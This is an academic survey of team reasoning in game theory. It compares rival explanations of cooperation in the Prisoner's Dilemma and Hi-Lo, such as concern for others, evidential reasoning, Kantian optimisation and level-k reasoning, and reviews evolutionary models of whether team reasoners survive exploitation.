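Cooperating is the better reply to cooperation if λ is below 0.8, and to defection if λ is below 0.4. So when λ is above 0.8 for both players, defecting is still dominant. Below 0.4, cooperating is dominant, but such a player cares more than one and a half times as much about the other's payoff as about her own. In between, each player does best by matching the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

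Equal concern, with λ at 1/2, falls in the middle range. Mutual cooperation is then worth 8 to each player, mutual defection 6 and one-sided defection 5. Gold and Sugden point out that this is a variant of Hi-Lo, with cooperating in place of high. Two players who care about each other exactly as much as about themselves are therefore no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they still face the Hi-Lo problem. Each should cooperate if she expects the other to, and defect if she doesn't.

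Concern for others can sometimes produce the same cooperation as team reasoning, depending on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who weighs both players' payoffs equally values mutual cooperation at 3, one-sided defection at 2.5 and mutual defection at 1. Cooperating is then dominant, because it yields 3 instead of 2.5 against a cooperator and 2.5 instead of 1 against a defector. It remains dominant as long as λ, the weight on a player's own payoff, is below 0.6. Between 0.6 and 0.8 each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does, and above 0.8 defecting is dominant.

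Gold and Colman make two mistakes about this game. They write that a λ of 1/2 turns it into Hi-Lo, which is true of the running example but not of the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, where no value of λ makes both mutual cooperation and mutual defection equilibria. They also write that players with λ = 1 would defect in order to benefit each other, although they had defined 1 as complete egoism. The claim would still be false with λ = 0, because in any Prisoner's Dilemma a player helps the other by cooperating, whatever the other does, so two complete altruists would cooperate. The philosopher Derek Parfit's "altruists' dilemma", which they mention here, has to arise in some other game.

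The two examples differ in the value of one-sided defection to the pair. When uF is greater than uD, each act of cooperation raises U whatever the other player does, so anyone who wants U to be high will cooperate whatever she expects her partner to do. When uF is less than uD, a lone cooperator lowers U, so someone who wants U to be high has to guess what her partner will do. A change of agent adds something to a change of preferences only in this second case.

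### Wanting the group's good and reasoning as a team

Bacharach distinguished a team benefactor, an individual who wants what is best for the group, from a team reasoner, who wants the same thing but also sees the decision as the group's. In Petersson's wording, the benefactor asks what I should do for us, and the team reasoner asks what we should do. He gives one Prisoner's Dilemma in which benefactors are certain to cooperate, which he calls the "team benefactor's delight", and another in which they face a Hi-Lo game.

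In the running example, a benefactor and a circumspect team reasoner can behave differently even if both take U to be the average payoff. Let p be the chance that the other player cooperates. A benefactor expects a U of 8p + 5(1 − p) if she cooperates and 5p + 6(1 − p) if she defects, so she cooperates when p is above 1/4. The circumspect team reasoner, who allows for the chance that others don't identify with the group, cooperates only when ω is above 1/2. The benefactor's threshold is always half the team reasoner's because the benefactor takes her partner's behaviour as given, whereas the team reasoner evaluates a plan for both players and has to count the harm done when either is the lone cooperator.

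This matters because, in the game with payoffs of 600, 500, 400 and 40, both the students and the online workers cooperated less often than Bacharach's threshold of about 0.62 allows. Benefactors need p to exceed only about 0.31, so benefactors with accurate expectations could have produced the rates in both groups. But individual concern for the group doesn't predict those rates, because benefactors who expect defection will defect, which could have led to no cooperation at all.

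### Fairness and kindness

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones behind. For two players, their formula is

value = own payoff − α × (amount by which I am behind) − β × (amount by which I am ahead),

where α is at least as large as β, and β is at least 0 and less than 1. In the running example, a player who defects on a cooperator is ahead by 10, so she values the outcome at 10 − 10β. She prefers mutual cooperation, worth 8, if β is above 0.2. But if she cooperates with a defector, she gets 0 and is behind by 10, which she values at −10α. That is never better than the 6 from mutual defection.

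Dislike of inequality can therefore make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium in every Prisoner's Dilemma, including the one where equal concern made cooperation dominant. Dislike of inequality also makes being exploited worse, so a player with α and β both at 0.5 has to be almost 80 per cent sure that her partner will cooperate before she does so herself.

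In Matthew Rabin's 1993 theory, people like to help those who mean to help them and to hurt those who mean to hurt them, and they act on these wishes more readily when the sacrifice is small. When both players cooperate, each is giving the other 8 when she could have given her 0, so each may be willing to return the kindness by giving up the extra 2 she would get from defecting. When both defect, each is giving the other 6 when she could have given her 10, so neither has been kind and neither has a reason to make a sacrifice. Once again, both outcomes can be equilibria.

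None of these motives explains why players choose high in Hi-Lo. The two players' payoffs are equal in every outcome, so there is no inequality to dislike, and a player who cares about the other ranks the outcomes just as a self-interested player would. Gold and Sugden add that when both choose low, each is already helping the other as much as she can, given the other's choice, so kindness gives neither a reason to switch.

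### Can payoffs imitate team reasoning?

*Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning* (Duijf, 2021) generalizes these observations in three results. A theory that ranks equal outcomes by how much everyone gets cannot remove mutual low as an equilibrium. No weighting of the two players' payoffs, with or without a dislike of inequality, can remove mutual low while keeping mutual high as an equilibrium. A theory like Rabin's cannot remove mutual low either, if the kindness of an action depends only on what a player could have done while the other's action stayed the same.

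But Duijf then constructs a transformation that does remove it. He supposes that people care about the group actions they take part in, and gives each player the value

γ × (own material payoff) + δ × (the highest U of any profile that contains my action).

In Hi-Lo, the best profile containing high has a U of 2 and the best one containing low has a U of 1, so mutual low is no longer an equilibrium if δ is greater than γ. In the running example, with U as the average, the best profile containing cooperation has a U of 8 and the best one containing defection has a U of 6, so cooperating is dominant if δ is more than three times γ. When γ is 0 and one profile is uniquely best for a team that includes everybody, each player's part of that profile is dominant, so an individual maximising these payoffs acts the same way as someone following the simple schema of team reasoning.

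Some change in payoffs can therefore reproduce team reasoning. Gold and Sugden's more careful claim, that it is hard to see how any such theory could do so credibly, holds up better. If one player chooses high and the other low, both get nothing. Yet Duijf's Player 1 values the mismatch at 2δ if she chose high and only δ if she chose low, because choosing high was her part of the better plan. To calculate these values, she has to rank the profiles for the group and find the best one that contains her action, which is most of what a team reasoner does. Duijf leaves open whether his players avoid collective reasoning altogether, since they might need it to arrive at U.

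One advantage of his version is that the two weights let a player balance her own payoff against doing her part, whereas most team reasoning theorists have her reason either as an individual or as a team member. But it reproduces only the simple schema. When γ is 0, his player cooperates in the running example even if she is sure that her partner will defect, whereas a team reasoner whose U is the average would defect.

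### Expecting others to choose as I do

The remaining rival explanations keep the players' payoffs the same but change how the players reason about each other. According to social projection theory, most people expect others to behave as they do, so a player who is inclined to cooperate thinks that her partner probably will too. The corresponding rule, which philosophers call evidential reasoning, is to choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out.

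Let r be the chance that the other player makes the same choice as I do. In the running example, I expect 8r from cooperating and 6r + 10(1 − r) from defecting, so I should cooperate if r is above 5/6. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 5/7. The psychologist Ilan Fischer built a theory of cooperation on this calculation, in which r is the player's impression of how similar her opponent is to her. In Hi-Lo, I expect 2r from choosing high and r from choosing low, so high is better whenever r is above zero.

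Gold and Colman give the usual objection to evidential reasoning, which is that it mistakes correlation for causation. If we are alike, my urge to defect is evidence that you will defect too. But resisting the urge doesn't change what you do, and I get more by defecting whatever you do. Most decision theorists accept this objection, though some still defend evidential reasoning. Most economists who model it treat it as a fact about psychology and don't claim that it is rational.

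Even as a description of how people think, this explanation requires players to make a large mistake about their partners. If 45 per cent of anonymous strangers cooperate and an experimenter pairs them at random, the chance of meeting a cooperator is 45 per cent whether a player cooperates or defects. To cooperate in the running example, a player has to believe that the chance of their partner making the same choice is over 83 per cent.

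### The argument from symmetry

Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players in identical positions must reach the same conclusion, whether or not they feel similar. Douglas Hofstadter later made the same argument under the name "superrationality". On this argument, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation.

Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, develop this into a rule for every symmetric game. Each player assumes that the other will cooperate with the same probability as she does, and chooses the probability that gives her the highest expected payoff. In the running example she cooperates for certain. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator were 20, she would cooperate with probability two-thirds, which is also the best plan for a team whose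 members must both use the same probability. In Hi-Lo she chooses high. Sasidevan and Sinha nevertheless present their players as selfish individuals. They think that ordinary game theory contradicts itself when it assumes that the players are equally rational and then lets one of them change her strategy alone.

Binmore objected that Rapoport and Hofstadter had ruled out the two outcomes in which the players act differently, and so had turned an individual decision into a collective one. Sasidevan and Sinha reply that their players can still end up in any of the four outcomes, since two people who each toss a coin may get different results. But the players must still use the same probability, so the restriction now applies to their probabilities instead of their actions. The ordinary theory is consistent with equally rational players reaching the same conclusion, because both defect. To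 test whether cooperating is rational, Player 1 has to ask what would happen if she chose differently, and Player 2's choice wouldn't follow hers.

### What if everyone did the same?

The economist John Roemer derives a similar recommendation from a moral idea. A Kantian optimiser takes the action that would give her the highest payoff if everyone took it. The name comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that you should act only on rules you could will everyone to follow, though Roemer grants that the connection is loose. In the running example, she would get 8 if everyone cooperated and 6 if everyone defected, so she cooperates. In Hi-Lo, she would get 2 if everyone chose high and 1 if everyone chose low, so she chooses high.

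A player may judge an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Istrate (2020) explains in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* that this evaluation may have nothing to do with what the others actually do. Critics call it magical thinking if she believes that her choice causes theirs. But she may simply regard it as the right way to decide, and Istrate cites experiments in which people do judge actions this way. Such a player, however, cooperates with a partner who she knows will defect, even in games where that is bad for the pair.

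The rule also works badly when the players need to do different things. In Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma", twenty people may each send in their name, and there is a prize only if exactly one person does. The best a Kantian can do is send hers in with probability 1/20. Each person then wins about 1.9 per cent of the time, and nearly two times in three the prize goes unclaimed. Istrate extends the rule to some games of this sort by letting the players follow a common procedure with shared random numbers, but doubts that a practical version exists for games in general. Team reasoners would also struggle in the Platonia dilemma, because twenty plans tie for best, one for each possible winner. But when a single best plan assigns different actions to different members, as when one driver should go and the other should wait, team reasoners have no difficulty, while asking "What if everyone did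 that?" gives the wrong answer.

### What would we agree to?

Two people who could talk before playing Hi-Lo would immediately agree on high. *Virtual bargaining* (Misyak and Chater, 2014) proposes that people who can't talk choose as though they had talked and reached an agreement. In this theory, a pair of strategies is a feasible agreement if neither player could gain at the other's expense by breaking it. Players choose the feasible agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement.

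In Hi-Lo, both ways of matching are feasible agreements, and matching on high gives both players more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is not feasible, because a player who broke the agreement would raise her payoff from 8 to 10 and leave her partner with nothing. The best feasible agreement is for both to defect. Misyak and Chater accept that their theory doesn't directly explain why so many people cooperate.

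The Boobytrap game was invented to show what the theory can do. It is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 30 each and mutual defection 20, with a third option of cooperating and also paying 1 for a trap, which leaves a defector with −100. Mutual defection is still the only Nash equilibrium, since a player always saves 1 by leaving out the trap. But if both buy the trap, they get 29 each and neither can exploit the other. A player could still secretly save the 1, but this would not harm her partner, so the agreement is feasible under the theory. The players can do better still by randomising, each buying the trap slightly more than one time in fourteen, which is just often enough to make defecting unprofitable. Two team reasoners who knew they were a team would not buy traps, because they would get 30 each by cooperating without them.

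Virtual bargaining also gives its own answer to the question of what a team wants. Suppose two people can match on an outcome worth 10 to one and 1 to the other, or on one worth 5 to each. A team that maximised the sum of their payoffs would take the first. Virtual bargainers would take the second, because the product of their payoffs, measured from 0, is 25 rather than 10. The bargain need not be fair, however, since what two people would agree to depends on their power. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* gives the example of a gangster who keeps a stolen watch that his frightened sidekick hands over, although a team that added up their utilities might give it to the poorer man.

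Studies of moral judgment provide some support for this. In *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, Le Pargneux (2025) reviews five experiments with twelve everyday scenarios, such as two colleagues deciding whom their shared cab should drop off first. People's views of what it was appropriate to ask or refuse favoured whoever had more bargaining power. Le Pargneux adds that it is unclear whether people in such studies imagine any bargaining or just see a mutually beneficial arrangement and act on it.

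The philosophical weakness is old. Gold and Colman borrow Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If we had agreed on high, I would have a reason to expect you to choose it. Since we haven't, I still need a reason to expect you to act as though we had.

### Strategic shortcuts

In strong Stackelberg reasoning, a player chooses as though her partner will foresee her choice and make the best reply to it. In Hi-Lo, the best reply is to match her choice, so she expects 2 from high and 1 from low, and chooses high. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 9, 8, 7 and 0, matching is again the best reply, so she expects 9 if she hunts the stag and 7 if she doesn't, and hunts it. Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2014), in *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*, report a proof that the method finds the best outcome in every two-player game where one outcome is best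 for both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, her partner's best reply to either action is to defect, so she expects 0 from cooperating and 6 from defecting, and defects.

The theory makes a prediction only if the resulting choices form a Nash equilibrium. In Hawk–Dove, each player would choose hawk as though the other would respond with dove, so both would get −5. That isn't an equilibrium, so the theory makes no prediction for this game. Pulford and colleagues recommend it over team reasoning because it keeps the assumption that people choose what is best for themselves as individuals. But they require the player only to act as though her partner will foresee her choice, not to believe it. The theory may well describe how some people think, but it doesn't explain why a rational player should act on something she doesn't believe.

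Level-k reasoning assumes that people think a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 player picks at random or by impulse. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. Cognitive hierarchy theory is similar, but each player replies to a mixture of all the levels below her. In Hi-Lo, high is the better reply to a random partner, so a level-1 player chooses it, and so do players at every higher level.

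Unlike a perfectly rational player, a level-1 player can assign even odds to her partner's choices without contradiction, because she thinks her partner isn't reasoning. The drawback is that every player above level 0 believes that others think less deeply than she does, and many of these players must be wrong. Pulford and colleagues consider the theory's failure in the Stag Hunt a more serious problem. Against a random partner, the stag yields 4.5 on average and the hare 7.5, so every player from level 1 up hunts the hare. This is a failure only to the extent that real people hunt the stag, and it isn't obvious that they do when a hare guarantees 7.

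In the Prisoner's Dilemma, level-k players with selfish preferences defect at level 1 and above, because defecting is dominant. Only level-0 players cooperate, and if they choose at random, half of them do. A cooperation rate of 40 per cent would then require 80 per cent of players to be at level 0, but Gold and Colman report that level 1 is the most common in experiments, followed by level 2.

Combining level-k reasoning with concern for the other player gives a much stronger alternative to team reasoning than either alone. In the running example, a level-1 player with weight λ on her own payoff expects 9 − 5λ from cooperating and 3 + 5λ from defecting, so she cooperates if λ is below 0.6. A level-2 player who expects her to cooperate also cooperates if her own λ is below 0.8. Players who are moderately kind and reason only one or two steps would therefore cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma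 and choose high in Hi-Lo, without a team. Defenders of team reasoning can object that this account needs two assumptions where theirs needs one, and that it makes success in Hi-Lo depend on underestimating one's partner, but it could still be a correct account of what people do.

### How the predictions compare

Among the single-assumption theories that keep the players' ordinary payoffs, only those that tie one player's choice to the other's predict both cooperation and high. An experimenter could separate them from team reasoning by telling a player what her partner has already done. If the partner has cooperated in the running example, a team reasoner also cooperates, since that gives a U of 8 instead of 5, but an evidential reasoner takes the 10 because her choice is no longer evidence about her partner's. If the partner has defected, a team reasoner whose U is the average defects, while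 a Kantian optimiser still cooperates. The test can't separate a team reasoner from a team benefactor, because they choose differently only when they don't know what their partner has done.

In the table, "either" means that each action can be part of an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't determine which one a player chooses. The team reasoning row assumes that both players are known to identify with the group and that U is the average payoff.

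| Theory | Prisoner's Dilemma (10, 8, 6, 0) | Prisoner's Dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | Hi-Lo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish best reply | Defect | Defect | Either |
| Equal concern for both players (λ = 1/2) | Either | Cooperate | Either |
| Dislike of inequality | Either if β is above 0.2, otherwise defect | Either if β is above 0.4, otherwise defect | Either |
| Reciprocal kindness, if strong enough | Either | Either | Either |
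| Duijf's participatory motives | Cooperate if δ is above 3γ | Cooperate if δ is above 4γ | High if δ is above γ |
| Social projection or evidential reasoning | Cooperate if r is above 5/6 | Cooperate if r is above 5/7 | High |
| Symmetry argument | Cooperate | Cooperate | High |
| Kantian optimisation | Cooperate | Cooperate | High |
| Virtual bargaining | Defect | Defect | High |
| Strong Stackelberg reasoning | Defect | Defect | High |
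| Level-k, selfish, level 1 and above | Defect | Defect | High |
| Level-k with equal concern, level 1 and above | Cooperate | Cooperate | High |
| Team reasoning | Cooperate | Cooperate | High |

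## Is it rational to identify with the team, and can team reasoners survive exploitation?

If a player identifies with the pair, and has enough reason to think that the other player does too, team reasoning leads her to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That leaves open whether she should identify in the first place. Schinner (2024), in *The Rationality of Team Reasoning*, calls this the justification problem and argues that team reasoning has so far moved the difficulty instead of removing it. We no longer ask why a rational player should cooperate, but we have to ask what Browne made the title of an article, *Why should we team reason?*

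### Could identifying serve a player's own goals?

Bacharach and Sugden both think that instrumental rationality can't settle whether to identify with the team, because it has to start from an agent who already has a goal. Susan Hurley disagreed, and thought that a theory of rational choice should specify which of the possible units of agency to form. In a passage quoted by Gold and Colman, she says that an individual can see that "a collective unit of which I am merely a part" can bring about results they prefer to any they could bring about alone.

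With payoffs 10, 8, 6 and 0, two team reasoners get 8 each, while two individual reasoners get only 6 each. But Player 1 decides only whether she identifies with the team, and whatever Player 2 does, she gets more as an individual reasoner who defects than as a team reasoner who cooperates. The choice between the two ways of reasoning is therefore another Prisoner's Dilemma, with identifying in place of cooperating.

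Identifying with the team could still benefit Player 1 if it made Player 2 more likely to cooperate, perhaps because Player 2 can tell what kind of person he is facing. The effect would have to be large. Even if identifying made Player 2 certain to cooperate, Player 1 would gain only if the chance of cooperation would otherwise have been below one half, since a player who reasons as an individual and meets a cooperator half the time already averages 8. In an anonymous one-shot game, there is no such effect.

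Hurley's argument runs into the familiar circularity problem in Hi-Lo, even though nobody there is tempted to defect. If Player 1 expects Player 2 to choose low, becoming a team reasoner and choosing high reduces her payoff from 1 to 0. Her own goals give her a reason to identify with the team only if she expects Player 2 to choose high, but then she would choose high as an individual anyway.

More basically, Gold and Colman question why the individual's goals should be the standard at all. The reason can't be that individuals make the choices. Strictly speaking, only the person at a given moment chooses, and economists sometimes model someone whose preferences change as a series of "timeslices", each with its own preferences. If whoever makes the choice set the standard, a student who would rather go out tonight would have no reason to revise for her exam, yet most people think that her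 whole self matters more than tonight's self.

Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Derek Parfit accepted that rationality belongs to the timeslice, and treated the requirement to do what is best for the person or the group as a moral one. Christine Korsgaard argued that the whole person has priority over the timeslice because it is rational to pursue projects over time. But her argument uses a richer, Kantian idea of rationality that applies to people's goals as well as to how they pursue them.

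The economist Nicholas Bardsley pointed out that someone who wonders whether to ask "What am I to do?" or "What are we to do?" has already taken up "a first person singular point of view", since she is asking what *I* should ask. If she asks instead which question *we* should ask, she has started from the plural. Asking who should decide which question to ask only repeats the problem. There is therefore no neutral place to begin, but it doesn't follow that an individual who asks the question has to answer it by looking at her own payoffs, so a moral answer remains possible.

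### Moral reasons for identifying

Donald Regan gave such an answer with his cooperative utilitarians. Because utilitarians count everyone's good equally, they can compare possible teams without first adopting any team's goals. Gold and Colman object that Regan's agents have already adopted a moral goal. A rational person who hasn't adopted one still needs a reason to do so, and philosophers have been looking for that reason at least since Plato's *Republic*.

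David Gauthier has tried for decades to show that cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is rational in the ordinary sense. In a 2013 article he contrasts maximising, which means making the best reply to what others do, with Pareto-optimising, which means aiming for an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Gold and Colman treat Pareto-optimising as team reasoning. Gauthier thinks that rational people must Pareto-optimise when they interact, because they would all accept this rule as part of a social contract. But he admits that he has no argument for making it part of instrumental rationality. His contract is also hypothetical, so it faces the same objection as virtual bargaining.

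Gold and Colman conclude that anyone who thinks people ought to identify with a group has to appeal to something beyond instrumental rationality, most likely morality. This seems right, but it doesn't favour the standard theory, because an economist who says that rational players must think as individuals also goes beyond instrumental rationality, which takes the agent as given.

Moral reasons also don't always support identifying with the other player. Two companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if both would profit from keeping their prices high but each could gain by undercutting the other. If their managers reason as a team, they cooperate at their customers' expense. The team payoff U covers only the team's members, so it leaves out the harm to customers, but a utilitarian would hope that both managers defect. Anyone who defends team identification on moral grounds therefore has to explain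 which groups a person should identify with.

Schinner divides the problem into three questions: why a person should identify with any team, which teams she should choose, and what she should do when they conflict with each other or with her own interests. Suppose a party supporter has a football match while the polls are open. Her party needs her to vote, her club needs her to play, and she herself would rather play.

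Schinner examines Elizabeth Anderson's 2001 answer, which builds on Korsgaard's idea that people have reasons to act only under some description of who they are. In Anderson's view, someone acting as a group member may act only on reasons that every member could act on. Suppose a party supporter is choosing between voting and playing football. If all the party's supporters stayed away because one vote makes hardly any difference, their candidate would lose, so as a supporter she should vote, though as an independent individual she should play football. Schinner argues that Anderson doesn't explain how this independent individual is related to the person's group identities, or why identifying with humanity as a whole should take priority over narrower loyalties. Schinner thinks Korsgaard's own theory could explain that priority, but only by giving up team reasoning.

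### What exploitation costs

Some people may identify with a group even if nobody can prove that they should. We can then ask whether team reasoning would survive in a population where people imitate those who do well, or where those who do well have more children.

Suppose that half of a large population are team reasoners who always cooperate and half are individual reasoners who always defect. They meet at random and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 10, 8, 6 and 0. A team reasoner gets 8 half the time and 0 half the time, for an average of 4. An individual reasoner gets 10 half the time and 6 half the time, for an average of 8. More generally, if a share s of the population are team reasoners, they average 8s and individual reasoners average 6 + 4s. Individual reasoners therefore do better by 6 − 4s, which is at least 2 for any value of s.

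Team reasoners do better if they tend to meet each other, which biologists call assortment. Let r now be the probability that a player meets someone of her own type for certain, while with probability 1 − r she meets a random member of the population. The averages become

team reasoner: 8r + 8s(1 − r)

individual reasoner: 6 + 4s(1 − r).

When team reasoners are very rare, s is close to 0, and they get 8r against the individual reasoners' 6, so they can enter the population only if r is at least 3/4. When nearly everyone is a team reasoner, s is close to 1, and a rare individual reasoner gets 10 − 4r against the others' 8, so team reasoners can persist only if r is at least 1/2. Between these values of r, the outcome depends on the initial share of team reasoners. With r at 0.6, for example, they spread only if they already make up more than three-quarters of the population.

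These conditions are demanding. If people inherited their way of reasoning and played only with their full siblings, r would be 1/2. Among strangers who meet once, r would normally be far lower.

Team reasoners who cooperate only under certain conditions are less exposed to exploitation. A circumspect team reasoner in this game defects when fewer than half of the population identify with the team, and one who demands assurance defects whenever she lacks it. But circumspection stops protecting team reasoners once they are common enough to cooperate. If eight people in ten are circumspect team reasoners, their average payoff is 6.4, while individual reasoners average 9.2.

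Amadae and Lempert (2015) report in *The long-term viability of team reasoning* that Bacharach looked to group selection for a solution. Individual reasoners do better than team reasoners within each group, but groups with many team reasoners might do better than other groups and grow faster. In the running example, a group needs a large share of team reasoners to gain this advantage. If pairs form at random within a group and team reasoners always cooperate, a group with half team reasoners averages 6 per person, the same as a group with none. A group with a quarter team reasoners averages 5.75, so a few unconditional cooperators make their group poorer.

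### Success in other games

Amadae and Lempert ask how team reasoners could survive without assortment or group selection. They start from Bacharach's observation that people face many kinds of games and probably don't evolve a separate way of thinking for each. Team reasoners might lose in the Prisoner's Dilemma but make up for it in Hi-Lo.

In their main model, random pairs play one-shot games, Hi-Lo a fraction x of the time and a Prisoner's Dilemma otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator loses c and gives her partner a larger benefit b. In Hi-Lo, players get β each for matching on high, nothing for matching on low, and lose γ each for failing to match. Team reasoners always cooperate and always choose high. Individual reasoners always defect, and since their reasoning doesn't determine a choice in Hi-Lo, they choose high with some probability h. The type with the higher average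 payoff becomes more common in the next period.

When team reasoners are the great majority, individual reasoners can't spread if

x > c/[(β + γ)(1 − h) + c].

The benefit b doesn't appear in this condition because both types receive it equally often from the same partners. The individual reasoner saves c in each Prisoner's Dilemma, and in Hi-Lo she loses β + γ whenever she chooses low and her partner chooses high.

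Amadae and Lempert give an example in which b = 2, c = β = γ = 1, and individual reasoners choose high half the time. Individual reasoners take over if fewer than half of the games are Hi-Lo, and team reasoners take over if more than 80 per cent are. Between these figures, whichever type is common enough at the start takes over. When 60 per cent of the games are Hi-Lo, team reasoners need to make up about 56 per cent of the population at the start.

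The result depends heavily on h. The table applies Amadae and Lempert's conditions to other values of h, with the rest of the example unchanged.

| How often individual reasoners choose high | Share of Hi-Lo games above which team reasoners hold out when common | Share above which they can enter when rare |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 67 per cent | 76 per cent |
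| 90 per cent | 83 per cent | 85 per cent |
| Always | Never | Never |

If individual reasoners always choose high, team reasoners lose in every mixture that includes any Prisoner's Dilemmas. In experiments, almost everyone chooses high. A defender can say that people do so because they are team reasoners, but then she has to show that individual reasoners would have done worse. Individual reasoners are also safe if they choose high very rarely, less than a third of the time in this example, because a lone team reasoner who chooses high among people who choose low keeps failing to match.

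Amadae and Lempert suggest that h could stay below 1 because real situations don't come with payoff tables. Suppose two people can hunt and share what they catch, or stay at home and wait to steal from the other. An individual reasoner expects to do better by stealing, so he stays at home. When his partner returns and catches him, they fight and both are badly hurt. Hunting together was best for each of them, but he mistook the game for a Prisoner's Dilemma. A team reasoner would have hunted even if she had made the same mistake about the payoffs, because she only needed to know that hunting together was best for the two of them.

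Amadae and Lempert also consider a "flexible" reasoner, who thinks as a team member in Hi-Lo and as an individual in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This player does better than a team reasoner in any mixture of the two games, unless switching between ways of thinking reduces the payoff. They set the average reduction at kx(1 − x), which is highest when the two games are equally common. Team reasoners then win if x is above c/k. Since x can't exceed 1, this is possible only if k is larger than c, the payoff a player gives up by cooperating. Recognising a Prisoner's Dilemma is probably not so hard that people would rather give up that payoff than make the effort.

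Circumspect team reasoners do much better in some games. If one-sided defection is worse for the pair than mutual defection, as it is with payoffs 10, 8, 6 and 0, they can always enter a population of individual reasoners. While they are rare, they lose nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they defect, and they do better in Hi-Lo. Once they are common enough to start cooperating, individual reasoners exploit them and their numbers may fall again. Their share of the population can then hover around the point where they switch between defecting and cooperating, which is one half in the running example. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, circumspection doesn't help, because a circumspect team reasoner whose U is the average cooperates however few others do.

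### Individual reasoners who learn

*Simulation of Group Agency* (Noichl and Marx, 2023) finds that flexible players also cause trouble for team reasoners. It simulates 100 players on a grid, each playing a mixture of Hi-Lo, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma with her neighbours. The team reasoners use Bacharach's circumspect form of team reasoning. They don't know ω, the probability that another player identifies with the group, so they try different values and keep those that have yielded high payoffs over about the last twelve rounds. The individual reasoners don't learn at first. They defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and choose at random, with fixed probabilities, in the other two games.

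Against these opponents, team reasoners do better when more of the games are Hi-Lo or Stag Hunt and worse when more are Prisoner's Dilemmas, much as Amadae and Lempert found. Noichl and Marx then let the individual reasoners learn ω in the same way. The individual reasoners then choose high and hunt the stag whenever team reasoners would, but they still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the team reasoners' advantage disappears. This is the strongest result against the idea that success in Hi-Lo makes up for losses elsewhere, because individual reasoners don't have to solve Hi-Lo by reasoning alone if they can learn from experience what their neighbours do.

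Elsenbroich and Payette (2020), in *Choosing to Cooperate*, are more optimistic about how team reasoners fare among free-riders. In their simulation, 100 players repeatedly decide whether to put a token into a common pot. The program triples the contents and divides them equally, so a player who contributes gets back only 0.03 of her own token's worth, but everyone gains 2 if everyone contributes. Team reasoners start out certain to contribute and individualists certain not to. After each round, every player changes her probability of contributing:

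new probability = (1 − α) × old probability + α × share of the others who contributed.

A high α means she reacts mainly to the latest round. Elsenbroich and Payette ran the simulation 4,500 times, usually for 500 rounds. They varied α from 0.1 to 1 and the starting share of team reasoners from 10 to 90 per cent. Team reasoners in the minority soon stopped contributing, and they fell noticeably behind the individualists only when α was 0.3 or less. Groups settled into either full cooperation or full defection, and the chance of full cooperation roughly equalled the starting share of team reasoners.

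Elsenbroich and Payette conclude that team reasoning isn't a strategy for "suckers" unless people adapt very slowly. However, the individualists in the model follow the same rule as the team reasoners and become more cooperative when others contribute. The difference between the two groups' contributions therefore shrinks by a fraction of about α each round, and over the whole game a team reasoner can expect to contribute only about 1/α more tokens than an individualist. That is ten tokens when α is 0.1, compared with the 1,000 that each player gains from 500 rounds of full cooperation. A determined free-rider who never contributed would gain much more. The simulation shows how cooperation can spread among people who adjust to one another, but no player works out what is best for the group, and successful types don't become more numerous.

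### Sharing intentions

Some economists have studied a close relative of team reasoning, the ability to form a shared intention and change actions together. Two people who would otherwise both defect could use it to switch to cooperation together. *Shared intentions* (Newton, 2017) found that in large classes of games this ability spreads even when it is rare, without group selection or assortment. Newton contrasts this ability with altruism and other preferences that lead people to act against their own reproductive success.

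Rusch (2017), in a paper also called *Shared Intentions*, tests the idea on symmetric two-player games with two actions per player and randomly drawn payoffs. Individuals decide whether to take part before they know which game they will face. "Loners" always stay out and receive a fixed payoff. "Maximiners" take part and choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad, so they defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. "Intention sharers" work out what two maximiners would do, look for an outcome that both players prefer, and do their part in it. They do this whoever their partner is, so maximiners can exploit them.

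There are twelve strategically different games of this kind, and in seven of them sharers and maximiners choose the same action. If all twelve are equally common, sharers take over from maximiners in a very large population if they start above 2/9 of it, and die out if they start below that. In smaller populations, chance makes it easier for rare sharers to spread. In Rusch's calculations for the same mixture of games, selection favours a single sharer replacing all the maximiners when the population has between 13 and 302 members.

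Loners can also help sharers. Suppose 40 per cent of games are Prisoner's Dilemmas and each of the other four games in which the two types differ makes up 10 per cent. Maximiners then do so badly against each other that loners replace them, and sharers can then replace the loners. But if Prisoner's Dilemmas are too common compared with the other four games, sharers can't survive even when they are the majority.

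Rusch shows that a general habit of looking for mutual gains can survive a fair amount of exploitation, but the competition is weak. A maximiner looks only at her own payoffs and never tries to predict her partner, so in the Stag Hunt she hunts hare even if everyone around her hunts the stag. Rusch defends this choice of opponent by arguing that simple rules probably came first in human evolution, but acknowledges that other opponents deserve study. An opponent who learned to hunt the stag but still defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma would presumably do to intention sharers what the learning individual reasoners did to Noichl and Marx's team reasoners.

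### What counts as success

*Team Reasoning from an Evolutionary Perspective* (Ade and Roy, 2023) traces the conflicting results in this literature to four choices that modellers make: what selection acts on, what counts as fitness for a team reasoner, which stage of decision-making to model, and which games people play. The choice about fitness is easy to overlook. A team reasoner aims to raise U, but modellers usually measure her fitness by her own payoff, so she scores badly whenever someone exploits her.

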